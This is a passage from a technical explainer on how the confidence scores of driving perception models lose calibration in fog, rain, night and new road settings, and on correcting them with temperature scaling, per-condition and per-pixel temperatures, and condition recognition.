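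The camera itself contributed to the drift. Like most cheaper thermal cameras, it showed relative heat instead of absolute temperature and readjusted itself at intervals, so the same person could look brighter after an adjustment than before. These findings are about accuracy, and the camera was on a fixed mount, so they don't measure how a moving vehicle's calibration drifts. But they give good reason to doubt that a correction fitted in one season will hold in the next.

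### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar images

One might expect a network to give low scores to images unlike any it has trained on. Nothing in the usual design makes it do so. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a pedestrian?", the network adds up weighted evidence into a margin m and converts it to a score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

Training sets the weights so that the scores fit the labels in the training data. The formula that turns a margin into a score has no term for how unfamiliar an image is, so a margin of 2 always gives a score of 0.88, even if predictions with that margin are no longer right 88% of the time.

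Training also tends to inflate the margins. The standard penalty for a correct prediction is −log s, which keeps falling as s approaches 1, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its penalty by enlarging its margins. Doubling a margin from 2 to 4 raises the score from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the decision.

A simplified example shows how fog then changes calibration, and why the error can go in either direction. Suppose the network relies on one measurement x, such as the contrast along an upright edge. In clear air, x averages 1 for pedestrians and −1 for other things, with a bell-shaped spread of variance 1 around each average, and half of all candidates are pedestrians. By Bayes' theorem, the calibrated score is

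s = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)),

and this is what the network learns. Now let 0.8 of the variance come from real differences between objects and 0.2 from sensor noise. Fog multiplies the averages by t and the real differences by t², but leaves the sensor noise alone. The true probability becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−2tx / (0.8t² + 0.2))).

The network still uses the old formula. It always gives candidates with x = 0.5 a score of 0.73. The table shows what happens to these candidates in fog with β = 0.02.

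| Distance | Share of contrast left (t) | Share correct at a score of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 73% |
| 35 m | 0.50 | 78% |
| 69 m | 0.25 | 73% |
| 115 m | 0.10 | 62% |

At 35 metres the network is underconfident. Fog shrinks the measurement, but it also shrinks the differences between objects that made the measurement unreliable, so a value of 0.5 is stronger evidence than it would be without fog. At 115 metres sensor noise dominates, and the network is overconfident. These errors could nearly cancel in a test that pools all distances. In the dark, the noise grows while much of the contrast may remain. If the total variance quadruples and the averages stay at 1 and −1, a score of 0.73 is right only 56% of the time.

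Real networks use thousands of measurements, so the example can't predict the size or direction of the error for a given detector. But it explains why people who measure calibration in bad weather find both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors moved from one setting to another, reports that they can become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary by class, object size and region. It also reports that calibration can get worse even after engineers have successfully adapted a network's internal features to the new setting.

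Underconfidence is most likely when bad conditions hide the hard objects and leave the easy ones. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m found 54% of people by day and only 32% at night, but the share of its "person" boxes that were right rose slightly, from 74% to 78%. If darkness lowers the confidence scores of the remaining boxes, those scores will understate how often the boxes are right.

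Look-alikes cause a different kind of error. The reflection of tail lights on a wet road matches the learned pattern for a car well, so the margin is large and the score is as high as for a real car. Lowering all scores in rain would therefore penalise real cars as much as reflections. Separating the two requires other information, such as a radar return or the fact that the "car" lies below the road surface.

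### How a change of road changes calibration

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector is trained in a city centre, where 20% of candidates (image patches that might contain a pedestrian) do contain one. The detector is calibrated there, so 80% of candidates with a score of 0.80 contain a pedestrian. The car then moves to a rural road, where 2% of candidates contain one. The light and the appearance of pedestrians and other objects are unchanged.

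The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. In the city, a score of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The odds before looking at the image were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the image multiplied them by 4 / 0.25 = 16. This factor depends only on what pedestrians and other things look like, so it stays the same on the rural road. There the starting odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204, and the image raises them to 16 × 0.0204 = 0.33. The probability is

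0.33 / (1 + 0.33) = 0.25.

So only a quarter of the boxes with a score of 0.80 are pedestrians, although nothing about the images has changed. In general, if π is the old share of pedestrians among candidates and π′ the new one, then

new odds = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

On the rural road, the detector is overconfident even at a score of 0.95, where only 61% of candidates are pedestrians. Outside a busy station, where half of all candidates are pedestrians, 94% of those scored 0.80 are pedestrians, so the detector is underconfident.

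The calculation assumes that the score reflects only the candidate's own appearance, which is rarely quite true. A detector's network also uses much of the surrounding scene. If it trained on both city and rural images, it may have learned to give lower scores against hedges, and applying the full correction would then count the same fact twice. The other candidates may also change. A rural road has fence posts instead of parking meters, and if fence posts look more like people than parking meters do, the factor of 16 no longer holds.

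Objects often become rarer in bad weather or darkness, because fewer people walk in heavy rain or at three in the morning. If a smaller share of predicted boxes is correct at night, the cause may therefore be partly darker images and partly emptier streets. To separate the two, an evaluator can compare day and night on roads with similar numbers of objects, or check whether the number of false boxes per image has changed. If that number stays constant while real objects become rarer, the share of correct boxes falls even with no loss of image quality.

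### Segmentation models in new cities and bad weather

The best-known measurement of how much calibration can worsen comes from *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023), which tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street images from 50 European cities in mostly good weather. The study then ran the same networks on IDD, which has images from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and on ACDC, which contains fog, rain, snow and night. It counted only the 19 classes that Cityscapes defines, so the test included no new kinds of object. The networks ranged from older ResNet designs to newer transformers, and the study measured ECE on 20,000 randomly chosen pixels per image.

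To compare how much segmentation and calibration worsened, de Jorge and colleagues divided each error by the lowest error of that kind that any model had on Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the relative segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer models and tripled for the ResNets. The relative calibration error rose about 40-fold for all of them, so the newer models' confidence scores were no more robust to bad weather than the ResNets', even though their labels were.

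The figure of 40 is large partly because the starting error was tiny. The study also gives ECE in percentage points for eight training variants.

| Test images | Range of ECE over the eight variants |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.7 to 1.9 points |
| IDD | 4.1 to 6.5 points |
| ACDC | 18.4 to 21.4 points |

Calibration error rose 11-fold in one variant of SegFormer, from 1.9 to 21.4 points, and 22-fold in one variant of Segmenter, from 0.8 to 18.6 points. Both ended with an average gap of around 20 points, which is more informative to anyone who uses the scores than the fold increase. Mask2Former had worse calibration on Cityscapes than these two models and showed a milder rise.

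The IDD result supports the point about roads, since ECE rose three- to eightfold for these variants when the main difference was the location. The streets also look different, so a change in how often objects appear is only one possible explanation. The study pools fog, rain, snow and night on ACDC, so we can't tell which of them harmed calibration most. Two other ways of measuring calibration error gave nearly identical results, so the result does not depend on the binning.

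Newer networks may do better. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025) tested 20 models built on a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection. They added simulated fog and rain to Cityscapes scenes. One model, trained on half of the labels, gave the following results in the heaviest fog and rain.

| | Clear | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
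| Mean IoU (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.728 | 0.652 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.017 |

In all 20 models, rain reduced accuracy more than fog did, but fog did more harm to calibration. An engineer who used lost accuracy to decide which condition to work on first would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The rain images also contained some simulated fog, so the study compared a mixture of rain and fog with a denser fog, and it does not establish why the mixture harmed calibration less. The ECE of 0.040 in fog is far below the 0.18 or more that de Jorge and colleagues measured on ACDC. The newer networks may not account for all of this difference, because simulated fog leaves out darkness, glare, wet lenses and unfamiliar streets.

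### Five detectors trained on clear days

Mahin and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison for object detection. They trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people, using 100 passes through 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of dashboard footage. Without any correction or further training, they tested the detectors on 3,563 more clear daytime images from BDD100K and on ACDC images taken in fog (490), in rain (1,661), in snow (496) and at night (487). They used the usual correctness rule, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The ECE results were as follows.

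| | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

DETR, a transformer, had the highest ECE of the detectors in every condition, reaching 0.579 at night. Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, had its highest ECE in rain. The published precision, share of objects found and object counts suggest that roughly 40% of DETR's boxes were correct in clear weather and 20% at night. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the share correct, and equals it when a detector is overconfident at every score. If that was true of DETR and the ECE covers the same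 boxes, its average score was about 0.83 in clear weather and 0.77 at night. The share correct fell by about 20 points but the average score by only about 6, much as one would expect of a network that cannot detect when an image is unfamiliar.

But weather may not be the main reason for the rise in ECE. In fog, DETR's average precision fell by only 3%, yet its ECE rose from 0.438 to 0.531, two-thirds of the total rise from clear weather to night. Faster R-CNN lost no average precision in fog, and its ECE still rose from 0.202 to 0.244. A possible explanation is that the foggy images contain fewer cars, 4.4 each on average compared with 11.1 in the clear ones. In fog, Faster R-CNN found slightly more of the cars (83% instead of 81%) and produced fewer false car boxes per image (about 6.6 instead of 9.6), but the share of its car boxes that were right fell from 48% to 35% because there were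 fewer cars to find. This is the rural-road effect from the worked example, and it could account for a good part of the rise in ECE that the study attributes to weather.

The YOLO results are harder to believe. The average precision of all three models fell by more than half at night, but their ECE was lower in every kind of bad weather than in the clear conditions they had trained on. One possible reason is the low-score pitfall, in which low-confidence boxes dilute ECE. The study gives no minimum score, so readers can test whether this explanation is plausible but can't confirm it.

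ECE can fall at night even if the calibration of confident boxes gets much worse. For YOLO11m, the ECE falls by a third, from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, and the published figures imply that the number of confident boxes reported per image falls from about 11.5 to 4.6. Suppose that the ECE also included enough low-confidence boxes to bring the total to 50 per image in both conditions, and that these extra boxes were perfectly calibrated. The confident boxes would then account for all the error, and their average calibration gap would rise from 0.021 × 50 / 11.5 = 0.09 in clear weather to 0.014 × 50 / 4.6 = 0.15 at night. The total of 50 is an assumption, but detectors do produce many low-confidence boxes when the minimum score is very low.

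If the ECE instead covers only the reported boxes, the average score must have fallen by almost exactly as much as the share of correct boxes, which fell from about 83% in clear weather to 68% at night. That could happen once by luck, but it would have to happen for three detectors in four unfamiliar conditions. Dilution therefore seems the likelier explanation, although only a new calculation with a stated minimum score could settle the question. Until someone publishes one, the YOLO figures are weak evidence that these detectors stay calibrated in the dark. They also can't support a ranking of the five designs, because the ECE of Faster R-CNN and DETR is too high for their boxes to have been diluted to the same extent.

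### Lidar, radar and fused detection

Most evidence on lidar and radar in bad weather is about accuracy rather than calibration. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested lidar detectors on two sets of scans recorded in snow and found that accuracy rose as the snowfall became heavier. The falling flakes added noise, but the vehicles in heavier snow also returned many more points, which outweighed the noise. Yang and Bos hypothesize that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and replaces shiny paint, which reflects a laser pulse in one direction, with a matt layer that scatters it back to the sensor. They have better support for their practical conclusion that sorting scans into light, medium and heavy snow can mislead if the objects in each group also differ in other ways. The same problem can affect measurements of calibration.

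The same applies to confidence scores, because a lidar detector's score depends heavily on how many points an object returns. That number falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car at 60 metres returns about a quarter as many points as it would at 30 metres. If drivers keep larger gaps in snow, the cars ahead return fewer points, and their scores may change for a reason unrelated to the falling snow. Comparing objects at similar distances removes this effect. Also matching them by number of points shows whether the falling snow itself has changed what a score means.

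Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its measurements are noisy and coarse, so designers usually combine it with other sensors. The fusion rule described earlier multiplies probabilities as if the sensors made independent errors, so it turns scores of 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.90. But a cloud of spray can register as an obstacle on both the camera and the lidar. The second sensor then adds little new evidence, and the combined probability should stay close to 0.80. The fused score can therefore be too high even when each sensor's scores are calibrated in rain, so engineers need to measure the calibration of the fused output separately in each condition.

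## Correcting confidence for the current environment

An engineer who has measured a gap between a network's confidence scores and its accuracy can often narrow it without retraining the network. Recalibration uses labelled data to fit a small function that converts each raw score into a better one. The function is quick to fit and easy to remove. However, a function that suits a clear afternoon is often wrong for a wet night, so the system needs several corrections, or one that adapts, and a way to detect the current conditions.

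### Temperature scaling

The raw outputs that a network converts into scores are called logits. Temperature scaling divides them all by one fitted number, the temperature T, before the conversion. For a yes-or-no question with logit m,

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)).

A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95 at a temperature of 1, 0.82 at 2 and 0.73 at 3. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 or 1. If the software provides only the scores, the engineer can recover the logit from a score s as ln(s / (1 − s)).

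To fit the temperature T, the engineer runs the model on labelled data it did not train on and picks the value that makes the observed outcomes most probable. If every detection had a logit of 3 and 73% were correct, the best T would be 3. Real logits vary, so the fitted T is a compromise across all the detections.

Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class comes out on top. For a detector with one logit per box, it also keeps the boxes in the same order, so average precision stays the same. But a temperature can't move a score across 0.5. The city detector that moved to a rural road needed its score of 0.80 lowered to 0.25, and no positive temperature does that. The odds formula for that case multiplies the odds by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant b to the logit:

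s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m/T + b))).

For the rural road, b = ln(0.0204 / 0.25) = −2.5. Fitting T and b together is called Platt scaling. As a rough guide, T needs a new value when image quality changes, and b needs one when the objects become more or less common.

### Isotonic regression and error bars

Isotonic regression assumes only that detections with higher raw scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. Suppose four groups of 100 detections each have raw scores near 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and 20, 45, 40 and 60 of them are correct. The drop from 45 to 40 violates the assumption, so the method merges the two middle groups and assigns both their average accuracy. The corrected scores are 0.20, 0.425, 0.425 and 0.60.

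A stepped correction curve can fix patterns of miscalibration that a single temperature can't. For example, the laser detector of Feng and colleagues was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident above. The curve needs more data, because each step depends on the detections that fall on it. Detections in merged groups also get the same score, which matters if a later module ranks boxes by score.

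Error bars need a separate correction, and the simplest multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor, r. For bell-shaped errors, the best r is the root mean square of the errors after dividing each by its stated standard deviation. If r is 1.8 in fog, the 90% interval for the car at 40 metres widens from 38–42 metres to 36.4–43.6 metres. Widening the bars doesn't correct a consistent error, such as placing cars too near, so the engineer should subtract any average error before computing r.

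If the errors are not bell-shaped, isotonic regression can correct the predicted percentiles instead. For example, if only 80% of true distances fall below the model's 90th percentile, the correction relabels that point as the 80th percentile and uses a larger distance as the 90th.

### Why a clear-weather correction fails elsewhere

The fog example from the previous section shows how the right temperature changes. There, t was the share of an object's contrast that survives the fog, and the true probability differed from the network's score by exactly a temperature of

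T = 0.8t + 0.2/t.

In clear air, t and T are both 1. In the dense fog of that example, the right temperature is 0.8 at 35 metres, 1.0 at 69 metres and 2.1 at 115 metres. A correction fitted on clear images leaves the scores unchanged at every distance, and one fitted in the fog would still be a compromise between near and far.

In segmentation networks, too, a temperature fitted in one set of conditions loses much of its benefit in others. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on 50 clean Cityscapes images and tested it on 400 others. It cut the ECE by 79% when the test images were clean, but by only 43% when they had strong artificial noise, blur, haze, brightening or compression. De Jorge and colleagues also fitted temperatures on Cityscapes. Calibration improved overall, most of all for the SegFormer networks,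 but calibration error stayed far higher on Indian streets and in bad weather than on Cityscapes.

Adding bad-weather images to the labelled set and fitting one temperature to everything does not calibrate the scores for each condition. In the earlier example of 900 day and 100 night detections, all with a score of 0.80, exactly 80% were correct overall. The best single temperature is therefore 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, even though the night scores are 27 points too high. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, found the same pattern when they fitted one temperature for an image classifier to a pool of 76 image sets covering different kinds and strengths of artificial damage. The classifier was much better calibrated on the pool than on many of the individual sets.

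### One correction per condition

The direct remedy is to fit a separate temperature in each condition. For the same detector, the fitted temperature is 0.87 by day, which raises a score of 0.80 to 0.83, and 11.5 at night, which lowers the same score to 0.53. A temperature of 11.5 moves nearly every score towards 0.5, a sign that the engineer should look for a better remedy than rescaling, such as night-time training data or a different sensor.

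Each condition needs its own labelled data, but not much. Temperature scaling fits one number using all the detections, so it needs roughly as many as a single bin of a reliability diagram. By the earlier estimate, that is about 246 independent detections, or about 1,180 if they come from 60 drives. Segmentation needs fewer images because every pixel has a label. When Kirscher and colleagues varied the number of Cityscapes images from 5 to 99, the results were largely stable from 25 upwards. However, those images came from varied street scenes, and 25 neighbouring frames from one drive would be much less useful.

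Rare conditions will still have too few detections to fit a reliable temperature. A sensible compromise is to take a weighted average of the logarithms of the condition's own temperature and the all-weather one, giving the condition's own value a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of independent detections and k is the number at which the two values count equally. For example, if k = 240, 60 independent detections from rainy nights give a fitted temperature of 3, and the all-weather temperature is 1.5, the temperature used for rainy nights is about 1.7.

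The gain from this correction depends on how different the conditions are. When De Jorge and colleagues took the calibration images from the same dataset as the test images, the error fell considerably in the unfamiliar settings. They treated all of ACDC as one setting, so separate temperatures for fog, rain, snow and night might reduce it further.

Engineers should judge such corrections within each condition, because the pooled ECE can rise even when calibration improves in every condition. De Jorge and colleagues prove this with a simple case. If day scores are 10 points too low, night scores are 10 points too high, and the two groups are equally large, the pooled error is zero. If separate corrections then leave both groups 5 points too high, the error in each group halves, but the pooled error rises from 0 to 5 points. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the ECE in each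 condition and averaging the results.

### Temperatures predicted from the image

A separate temperature for each condition requires a name for the current condition, and weather rarely comes in neat categories. Yu and colleagues let the network's own view of the image choose the temperature. Their method, multi-domain temperature scaling, has three steps:

1. Fit a temperature T_k on labelled images from each known condition k.
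2. Run every image through the network and record its features, the list of numbers Ψ that the network computes just before the logits. Then use linear regression to find weights θ so that Ψ · θ comes as close as possible to T_k for the images from condition k.
3. For a new image, compute Ψ · θ and use the result as its temperature.

Only the fitting needs condition labels. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, on kinds of images not used in the fitting. The classifier was a ResNet-50 in each case.

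| Images | No correction | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial damage | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| Cells under a microscope | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| Landmarks | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

The microscope result is impressive, especially since fitting used only four batches of experiments and testing covered 14 others. But the gain can be tiny. For a transformer on the damaged photographs, the error fell only from 4.01 to 3.86. More flexible regressions did not do noticeably better than the linear one.

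None of these tests involved driving, detection or segmentation. A linear formula can also return a temperature near or below zero for an unusual image, so a vehicle would need to limit the temperature to a range that engineers have tested. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new condition resembles the known ones or mixes them. That expectation is plausible for drizzle at dusk, but not for the first snow if the labelled data contained no snow.

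De Jorge and colleagues tested a related idea on street scenes. They sorted the calibration images into 16 clusters with similar features, fitted a temperature for each cluster, and gave every new image the temperature of the nearest one. This helped little in bad weather when the calibration images came only from Cityscapes, because the clusters contained only fair-weather daytime scenes and a night image had no good match. Randomly changing the colour, brightness and contrast of some calibration images did not reliably help. When the calibration set also included images from India and from bad weather, night images were matched to night clusters, and the calibration error dropped to about what it was with a correction fitted on the test dataset itself.

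The same study tested a correction with a separate temperature for each pixel. A small network takes the image and the logits and outputs a map of temperatures, so it can reduce confidence more at a blurred edge than on the road surface. Even when fitted on Cityscapes alone, this was clearly the best of the three corrections in bad weather. For some models it also beat a single temperature fitted on bad-weather images. The paper shows these gains in charts but doesn't list the values.

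A version of the small network that received only the image did better in bad weather than one that received only the logits, but the logits were more useful on Cityscapes. This suggests that visible signs of darkness or fog help to set the temperature. When de Jorge and colleagues added Indian and bad-weather images to the calibration set, the error fell further in those settings but rose noticeably on Cityscapes, which may be because images with large errors dominated the fit. A team that uses such a network therefore has to recheck its calibration in clear weather whenever it adds labelled data from bad weather.

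### Do per-pixel temperatures hold up?

The July 2026 study by Kirscher and colleagues had less favourable results for per-pixel temperatures. They trained five networks on Cityscapes, averaged the networks' logits, fitted each correction on 50 clean images, and applied it unchanged to damaged ones. The ECE was as follows.

| Correction | Clean | Mild damage | Strong damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
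| One temperature | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| Per-pixel temperatures, original form | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.072 |
| Per-pixel temperatures, revised form | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.110 |

In its original form, a per-pixel correction with about 3,500 fitted parameters did no better than a single temperature. One reason may be that it took raw logits as input. Adding the same offset to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 3 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 13 and 10. A small network that takes raw logits can still assign the two cases different temperatures, and the offset varies a lot across real images. The revised form takes the logarithms of the probabilities as input, which removes the offset.

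The revised form reduced the ECE under strong damage from 0.071 to 0.063. But averaging the five networks' probabilities instead of their logits, and then applying one temperature, gave an ECE of 0.062. This method labelled the images slightly less well, with a Dice score (a measure of overlap, from 0 to 100) of 68.2 instead of 70.2.

Matrix scaling is a more flexible correction, but it can change the labels themselves and make them less accurate. It replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which takes 420 fitted numbers for 20 classes. On strongly damaged images, it changed the labels of 8.1% of pixels, and the Dice score fell from 70.2 to 64.4. On clean images, about half of its changes made a correct label wrong, and 30% made a wrong label correct. Kirscher and colleagues also prove that if a correction of this form never changes the top class, it is the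 same as temperature scaling.

This does not refute the earlier result, because de Jorge and colleagues used real fog, rain, snow and darkness, while Kirscher and colleagues used artificial damage and only 50 calibration images. A third comparison gave a result between these two. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted both corrections on Cityscapes and tested them on the real bad weather in ACDC, using the DAFormer network. One temperature gave an ECE of 0.202 and per-pixel temperatures gave 0.193, a reduction of less than 5%. It therefore seems best to start with one temperature and switch to per-pixel temperatures only if they do better on labelled bad-weather images not used for fitting.

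### Information about the optics

If blur from a windscreen causes part of the miscalibration, the correction could use information about the blur. Wolf and colleagues describe the optics with one number for defocus and two for astigmatism, which blurs lines in some directions more than in others. They again used street images with simulated blur, and trained a single network to label the pixels, restore the sharp image and estimate the three numbers. A second network takes the logits and the three estimates and outputs one temperature for the whole image.

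Choosing a temperature for each image from the logits alone reduced the calibration error by more than one percentage point compared with a fixed temperature. Adding the optical estimates reduced it by about another 0.025 points. Wolf and colleagues retrained the second network 11 times and found this further reduction statistically significant for medium and strong blur, but not for nearly perfect optics.

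They argue that even this gain matters at scale. For 10 million cars that each drive 200,000 kilometres, they multiply the total distance by the gain and get an added safety margin of 500 million kilometres. That step is hard to accept, because the calibration error is not the share of the distance that a car drives unsafely. Converting it into kilometres would require knowing how the car uses the scores.

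The small gain makes sense because the network estimated the blur from the same image used to compute the logits, so the estimates added little new information. A factory measurement of each windscreen might add more, but this experiment did not test that. For now, the result supports choosing a temperature for each image more strongly than it supports adding optical data.

### Learning from unlabelled bad-weather images

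Fleets collect far more images than anyone can label. DA-Cal, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, uses labelled images from clear weather and unlabelled ones from bad weather. It builds on self-training, in which a network labels the unlabelled images and then trains on its own labels.

The labels can be hard or soft. If the network gives a pixel a 70% chance of being road and 30% of being pavement, the hard label is "road" and the soft label keeps both probabilities. Li and colleagues noticed that training on soft labels alone made segmentation much worse, and blamed poor calibration. They therefore look for temperatures that make the soft labels more useful for training:

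1. A small network proposes a temperature for every pixel. A temporary copy of the segmentation network takes one training step on the resulting soft labels.
2. The method tests the copy on images pasted together from clear and bad weather. The clear parts have true labels and the bad-weather parts have the network's own hard labels. It then adjusts the small network so that the copy would do better on this test.
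3. The real segmentation network trains on true labels, hard labels and the corrected soft labels. The cycle then repeats.

The theoretical argument for DA-Cal is that perfectly calibrated soft labels give the same average training penalty as hard labels. This is true if the hard labels are drawn at random with the right probabilities. For example, among pixels that are most likely road but have a 30% chance of being pavement, 30% would be labelled "pavement". But DA-Cal's hard labels always use the most likely class, so all of these pixels are labelled "road". The case for DA-Cal therefore depends on its results.

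When DAFormer was adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC, DA-Cal reduced its ECE from 0.228 to 0.122 without using any ACDC labels. This was slightly lower than the 0.126 for the same design trained on labelled ACDC images. With DiDA, a stronger self-training method, the error fell from 0.176 to 0.099, compared with 0.088 when labels were used. In a separate test from computer-game images to Cityscapes, the segmentation score also rose, from 68.3 to 69.4. Li and colleagues give every class equal weight in the ECE, so these ECE values are not comparable with the 18 to 21 points that de Jorge and colleagues measured on ACDC.

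The second step still has a weakness because it uses the network's own hard labels as the standard for the bad-weather parts. If the network consistently mistakes reflections of tail lights for cars, the soft and hard labels contain the same error, and the test cannot reveal it. DA-Cal also retrains the segmentation network, so a team has to repeat its safety tests more extensively than it would after fitting a plain temperature. The team still needs a modest labelled set from bad weather to check that the correction worked.

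### Recognising the current condition

A system with one correction per condition has to identify the current condition, and the detector's camera can help. One small classifier takes the image and outputs probabilities for clear weather, rain, fog or snow, and another does the same for a dry, wet or snow-covered road. These classifiers need little compute, but they depend on the same lens as the detector. Dirt on the lens could make a clear day look like fog, and darkness can hide rain.

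Other sensors fail for different reasons, which makes them useful as a check. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much reflects back, which falls when water drops on the glass let some of the light escape. It detects water on only one patch of glass, so it registers spray from a lorry as rain and can't detect that a road is still wet after a shower. A light sensor, or the camera's exposure time and amplification, indicates how noisy the image is likely to be. The time and the vehicle's position and heading are enough to predict when the sun will be low and straight ahead.

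Fog calls for a number instead of a category. Lane markings are convenient for estimating it, because the paint and the asphalt stay much the same along a stretch of road. If the contrast between them is C₁ at distance d₁ and C₂ at a greater distance d₂, the fog density is

β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

A contrast of 0.27 at 20 metres and 0.12 at 60 metres gives β = 0.02 per metre. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β, or 150 metres here. From β and the distance to an object, the system can compute the fraction of contrast left and choose a temperature for that object rather than for the whole scene. Worn paint and uneven light make single estimates unreliable, so averaging over many markings helps.

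Maps provide a lot of information about which objects to expect, but little about the weather. If labelled drives show that 20% of candidates are pedestrians in city centres and 2% on rural roads, the system can use the map to identify the current type of road and select the constant b for it. This is safer for broad types of road than for single streets, where a market day or a football match can reverse the usual pattern.

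A robot that repeats its routes can also keep a record of how often its detections were right at each place. Such a record captures causes that nobody thought to name, such as a shop window that reflects passers-by. Early counts are unreliable, so the system should start from its general experience. Suppose it expects 80% of detections at some score to be correct and treats this expectation as worth 10 observations. If only 3 of the first 10 detections at a junction are correct, the estimate becomes

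(8 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.55.

The robot needs outcomes to build this record, and the record goes out of date when the shop closes or the season changes. This approach suits a delivery robot or an inspection drone better than a car on an unfamiliar road.

### Mixed and misrecognised conditions

When the classifier is unsure, choosing the likeliest condition throws information away. Let w_c be its probability for condition c and g_c(s) the corrected score in that condition. The blended score is

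Σ_c w_c · g_c(s).

Suppose the right temperature is 1 on a dry day and 3 in rain, and the classifier gives rain a probability of 70%. For a logit of 3, the blended confidence is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.80, while choosing rain outright would give 0.73. Averaging the temperatures gives 0.78, which is close here but has no justification in probability theory. The blend is correct only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so the engineer has to check their calibration and correct it as well.

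Blending works when the system is unsure which condition applies, but not when conditions occur together. Suppose the right temperature is 1.5 for rain by day and 2 for a dry night. A logit of 3 then gives scores of 0.88 and 0.82, and every blend lies between them. On a rainy night both problems apply, and the true share of correct predictions may be lower than either score. If there is no labelled data for the combination, multiplying the temperatures is a reasonable first guess, which here gives a temperature of 3 and a score of 0.73. This assumes that rain does the same relative harm in the dark as in daylight. Headlights on a wet road make that doubtful, so combinations that occur often should have their own labelled drives.

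If the classifier mistakes 10% of rainy frames for dry ones, detections with a logit of 3 in those frames get a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.73. The average error for such detections in rain is only about 2 points, but the error in the misclassified frames is 22 points. Those frames are the hardest to classify, and objects in them may also be harder to detect.

Grouping the labelled data by the classifier's output instead of by the true weather can reduce the problem. If 10% of the frames classified as dry are really wet, the share correct in that group is 0.93 rather than 0.95, and a correction fitted on the group accounts for the classifier's usual mistakes. This works as long as the proportion of wet frames in the group stays the same. In a wet November, 30% of the frames classified as dry might be wet, and the share correct would fall to 0.89.

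The reported condition also shouldn't flicker from frame to frame. If it alternates between dry and rain, a pedestrian's score jumps between 0.95 and 0.73, and a tracker with a threshold of 0.8 repeatedly loses the pedestrian. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over several seconds prevents this for rain, fog and road surface. Light needs a faster response because a car can enter a tunnel in less than a second. The system can also use a map to anticipate the tunnel.

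### Choosing a correction

The best choice depends mainly on the number of conditions and the amount of labelled data for each. The figures below are rough counts of independent detections and assume the precision used earlier (5 points near a score of 0.8).

| Labelled data | Number of conditions | Correction to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | Any | One temperature, with little trust in the scores outside clear weather |
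| Clear weather, plus many unlabelled bad-weather images | Any | A method such as DA-Cal, checked on a small labelled set |
| About 250 detections in each condition | Up to about six | One temperature per condition, with a constant b where objects become rarer or more common |
| Fewer than 250 in most conditions | More than six | A temperature predicted from image features, or separate temperatures averaged with the all-weather one |
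| About 2,500 or more in each condition | Up to about six | Isotonic regression, if a reliability diagram shows a shape that a temperature can't fit |

The limit of six conditions is a matter of judgement. With more than six, labelling and recognising the conditions usually becomes harder than fitting the corrections. Kirscher and colleagues found no correction that was best on every dataset and measure, and recommend comparing several on data not used to fit any of them. For a vehicle, that comparison should include at least one condition left out of the fitting data entirely, such as all the snow drives, because the vehicle will eventually meet weather that nobody labelled. After choosing a correction, the team also has to reset the detection thresholds for each kind of weather. Any later update made while driving needs its own safeguards.

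## Setting detection thresholds with a limit on missed objects

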